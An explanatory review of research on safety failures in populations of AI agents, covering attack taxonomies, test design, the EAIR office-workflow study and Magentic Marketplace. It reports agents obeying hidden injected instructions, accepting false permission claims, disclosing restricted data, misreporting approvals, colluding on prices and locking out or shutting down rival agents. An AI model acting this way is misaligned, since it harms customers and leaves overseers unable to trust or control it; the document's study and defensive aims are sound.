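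In *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*, a survey of 197 works, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) follow an attack from its entry point through the agents to the harm. They distinguish four roles interaction can play. A team may only inherit a weakness, as when an agent obeys a malicious email just as readily alone as in the team. Interaction may amplify the weakness, for instance by carrying the instruction to agents with more permissions. It may create a new failure, as when harmless fragments of a request become harmful once agents combine them. Some failures, such as collusion, exist only as a relation between agents.

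A tester can tell the first three cases apart by removing the link between agents and checking whether the failure stays the same, shrinks or disappears. This does not work for collusion, because two agents with no link have nothing to collude about. The tester would instead need to keep the link and vary something else, such as whether the agents can talk privately.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, draws on a year of simulated attacks against deployed systems. The attacks exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. Attackers wore people down with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked acceptable. Microsoft added seven failure modes, including one in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or false permissions and a coordinating agent accepts the claim. Most of the other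 six can affect an agent that works alone, so the taxonomy is more about systems of models, tools and people than about populations of agents.

| Framework | What it examines | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and Knight | Collectives of agents | Argument from Moltbook |
| Bisconti and colleagues | Groups of increasing size | Concepts, with experiments planned |
| Pierucci and colleagues | Local rules of interaction | A method, applied to one simulated news feed |
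| Yang and colleagues | The full path of an attack | Published studies by others |
| Microsoft | A deployed system with its tools and approvals | A year of simulated attacks |

Microsoft's evidence is closest to real use, but its article describes frequencies only in words such as "very high". Yang and colleagues' distinctions are the most useful for deciding whether a given harm depends on interaction, because each implies a comparison that someone can run.

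### How to test a population

A population test of the invented office would start with the models, tools, permissions and shared log that the company uses. The tester would run each agent alone, then run the agents connected, changing one feature at a time. For example, the tester could give the agents private logs, route all their messages through one hub, run half of them on a second model, or vary whether their memory files carry over from week to week or start empty.

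The tester also needs to plant events, since serious failures may be too rare to wait for. One event might be a harmless instruction to add a certain word to every report, and another might be a shortcut recorded in the log as accepted. Some runs should have no planted event, to measure how often the problem arises without one. Others should contain a true and urgent warning, to check that the defences let it through.

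The number of runs grows quickly as testers vary more features. Three patterns of links, two mixes of models, two kinds of memory and four kinds of event give 48 combinations, or 960 runs if the tester repeats each one 20 times. Changing only one feature of the normal set-up at a time leaves 5 arrangements, which take 400 runs to test with all four events. This approach could miss a failure that needs two changes together, such as the "accepted" label and the second link in the calculation above.

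Testers should judge how certain a result is by the number of runs, not the number of agents. Agents that read one another's work influence one another, so a thousand agents in a single run may provide little more evidence than a few. Even if none of 20 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

Four measurements would describe most of the harms that spread through a group:

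- **Onward transmissions** are the number of other agents to which each affected agent passes an instruction or habit. The tester should report the largest values as well as the average, to reveal any hubs.
- **Change after exposure** is the difference in behaviour between agents that receive a message and similar agents that receive a neutral one. The tester must choose at random who receives which.
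- **Independence of judgements** requires each agent to record an answer before and after it reads the others, so that the tester can see whether their errors become more alike.
- **Recovery time** runs from a correction, such as deleting a false claim, until behaviour returns to its normal level. Runs that never recover belong in the result. An average that leaves them out would hide the worst outcomes.

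Bisconti and colleagues suggest similar measures. Their "contagion velocity" is the time an error takes to reach half of the agents, so a lower number means a faster spread. An error that stops at 40% of the agents never reaches that point, so a tester would also need to report the share of agents it reached.

### EAIR as a worked example

The EAIR study applies much of this approach to office work. Ma and colleagues built five small workflows, each with a rule that the organisation as a whole had to keep, and ran them 1,158 times with models from seven developers. In the customer-credit workflow, five service agents handled successive contacts from one customer. They could check earlier payments, and a finance agent reviewed requests above an agent's individual limit. A payment ledger showed whether the total stayed under the shared cap.

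| Workflow | Failure | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Customer credits | Combined payments exceed the cap | 47 of 60 |
| Incident report | Official report wrongly blames a supplier | 24 of 120 |
| Sales discount | Email to the customer misstates whether the discount was approved or submitted for approval | 38 of 150 |
| Request for staff or other restricted data | Someone without permission receives it | 70 of 90 |
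| Contract review | Work goes to a reviewer without the necessary policy documents | 149 of 240 |

The incident-report row covers only runs in which a vice-president with power over the reviewer blamed the supplier. The false accusation entered the report in 20% of those runs, compared with 1.7% when an intern made the same claim. Reviewers also opened fewer records when the claim came from the vice-president. In a smaller experiment, power over the reviewer seemed to matter more than job title, but with 12 runs per condition this could be chance.

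No model was safest in every workflow. Grok 4.3 misreported the discount in only 1 of 15 runs, but it disclosed restricted data in all 9 runs of another workflow. The numbers for individual models are very uncertain. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra exceeded the credit cap in 2 of 6 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 70%. But the models' rankings differed between workflows by more than Ma and colleagues would expect if one ranking held for all workflows, so a model's good result on one interaction risk is a poor predictor of its result on another.

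The study recorded separately whether a rule was broken, whether the harm reached the final output and whether the agents completed their task, which matters because later steps often caught mistakes. In the discount workflow, they corrected 60 of 96 errors before the customer saw them. Most contracts went to the wrong reviewer, but the failure persisted through approval in only 6 of 240 runs. The data workflow had no such protection, and the agent that relayed answers passed on 70 of 73 improper disclosures. The specialist agent could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but did not in any of the 90 runs.

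Ma and colleagues then used AI agents to diagnose the failures, change the workflows and review the changes. One repair passed the requester's permissions along with the request. Another required independent evidence before a cause entered the official report. In 100 new runs, 20 for each repaired workflow, the original failures occurred only 3 times. But a new audit of those runs found 30 other problems. The runs also used only one model set-up, so the repairs may work less well with others.

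The AI auditor's findings need checking too. When it had to fill in a structured report that cited specific steps, 80 of its 81 findings cited real steps in the log. When it was asked only for a written assessment, 42 of 87 did. A real citation does not prove that a finding is correct, but it lets a person check it quickly.

### Better models

One objection to all this work is that better models will remove the problem, and *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) supports that objection. In this simulated market from Microsoft, assistants bought meals or hired contractors for customers, and other agents represented the businesses. Some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Businesses that used hidden instructions often received every payment from assistants running on GPT-4o and two small open models, while Claude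 Sonnet 4.5 was virtually immune to all the tactics.

Yet Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness. In some conditions it always accepted the first offer it received. All the models chose the first offer in at least 60% of cases, so a business could gain more from answering quickly than from improving its food. This bias does customers no harm when the offers are equally good, but when a search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. *Magentic Marketplace* suggests that haste was partly responsible. A tester could find the bias by sending scripted offers to one assistant, but a test for manipulation would not reveal it.

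Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, contrast the "nearly immune" Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 agents that spread a malicious message across a network. This contrast is weak evidence against the objection because Sonnet 4.5 was not in the network test. The paper also reports that such messages passed through more than 100 agents, but Microsoft's original account of the relay test describes six agents on a platform of more than 100.

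Newer models cooperate better in some respects. Anthropic gave three agents contradictory orders to rewrite the same program in different languages, without telling them about one another. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, locked accounts, and wrote scripts to shut down one another's work. Most conflicts between agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, while 98% of those between Mythos 5 agents ended in a truce. But some of the stronger agents locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater ability also made agents more effective in the early conflict.

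The objection is therefore right about many injection attacks and partly right about cooperation, but it is weaker for failures that no model has been trained to avoid. EAIR included no models from Anthropic, Google or the GPT-6 series, so the newest models might do better on its workflows. But an owner who buys a better model cannot upgrade the other people's agents that it interacts with.

### Ordinary system security

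Another objection is that these are familiar security problems with known solutions. Much of Microsoft's advice supports this. It recommends that companies verify each agent's identity cryptographically, refuse to grant permissions on an agent's word alone, and pin outside tools to specific versions. Microsoft compares one of the new failure modes it lists to the "confused deputy", an old problem in which a program with high privileges misuses them on behalf of someone with fewer. The EAIR repair that passed the requester's permissions along with the request is a standard remedy for this problem.

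Such controls restrict who may send a message or take an action, so they are less useful when every message and action is allowed. In one experiment by Anthropic, agents shared a system that could run a limited number of jobs. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. A limit on requests would have helped, but someone first had to realise that agents that each acted sensibly would all choose the same strategy.

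Prices are harder to control. In an Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents selling goods that cost each of them the same had instructions to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they openly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny using the public price list. Access controls can't prevent this without hiding the prices that buyers need.

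Yang and colleagues' definition of security also leaves out some harms, because a change in accuracy or agreement counts as a security failure only if it violates a property stated in advance. A group of agents that slowly becomes confident in a false claim may not violate any such property. Ordinary security is necessary and probably the cheapest protection, but an owner who relies on it alone would have no reason to measure independence or recovery time.

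### Simulations and real populations

A third objection is that simulations exaggerate the danger. Their designers usually choose situations in which a failure is possible, and EAIR's customer-credit workflow included a customer who tried to take advantage. Simulated agents are also often near copies of one another. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

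Simulations can also err in the other direction. The agents in *Magentic Marketplace* did not learn from earlier purchases, so businesses could not discover that fast replies won customers and adapt. Short runs leave out habits that take weeks to form, and attackers in real markets can keep trying until something works.

The objection is strong against any claim about how often a harm will occur. For example, a failure in 47 of 60 simulated runs does not mean that most companies overpay their customers. The objection is weaker against findings about causes, where the same simulated agents behave differently after one change. The final step proposed by Pierucci and colleagues, a comparison with real deployments, is the best way to settle the matter, but it is difficult at present because companies rarely publish records of what their agents read and did.

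### Agents with different owners

In EAIR, one organisation controlled all the agents, the rules and the logs, so it could find the fault and repair it. On an open platform, nobody has that control. Campbell and Knight ask who is responsible "when a pattern emerges that no one explicitly coded", but do not answer.

A practical starting point is to hold each party responsible for what it can change, though the law may divide liability differently. In a market like Microsoft's, a model's developer can train it to compare offers before buying, and a customer can limit how much their assistant spends. The market's operator decides who may join, in what order offers appear and how long records are kept. It could also hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together, so that speed no longer decided the sale.

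It works less well for harms that no party can see from its own records. Suppose ten companies' purchasing agents all trust the same false report about a supplier. Each company sees one reasonable decision based on what appeared to be several sources. Only someone who can compare the ten logs would notice that the sources were the same.

Pooling logs has drawbacks. Yang and colleagues point out that a monitor with a wide view detects more, but that it gathers sensitive information in one place and requires everyone to trust it. The companies might be willing to share only limited data, such as the origin of each claim and the time an agent received it, without the contents of their messages. That would be enough to trace the false report to its source, but not to identify agents that had reworded it without recording where it came from.
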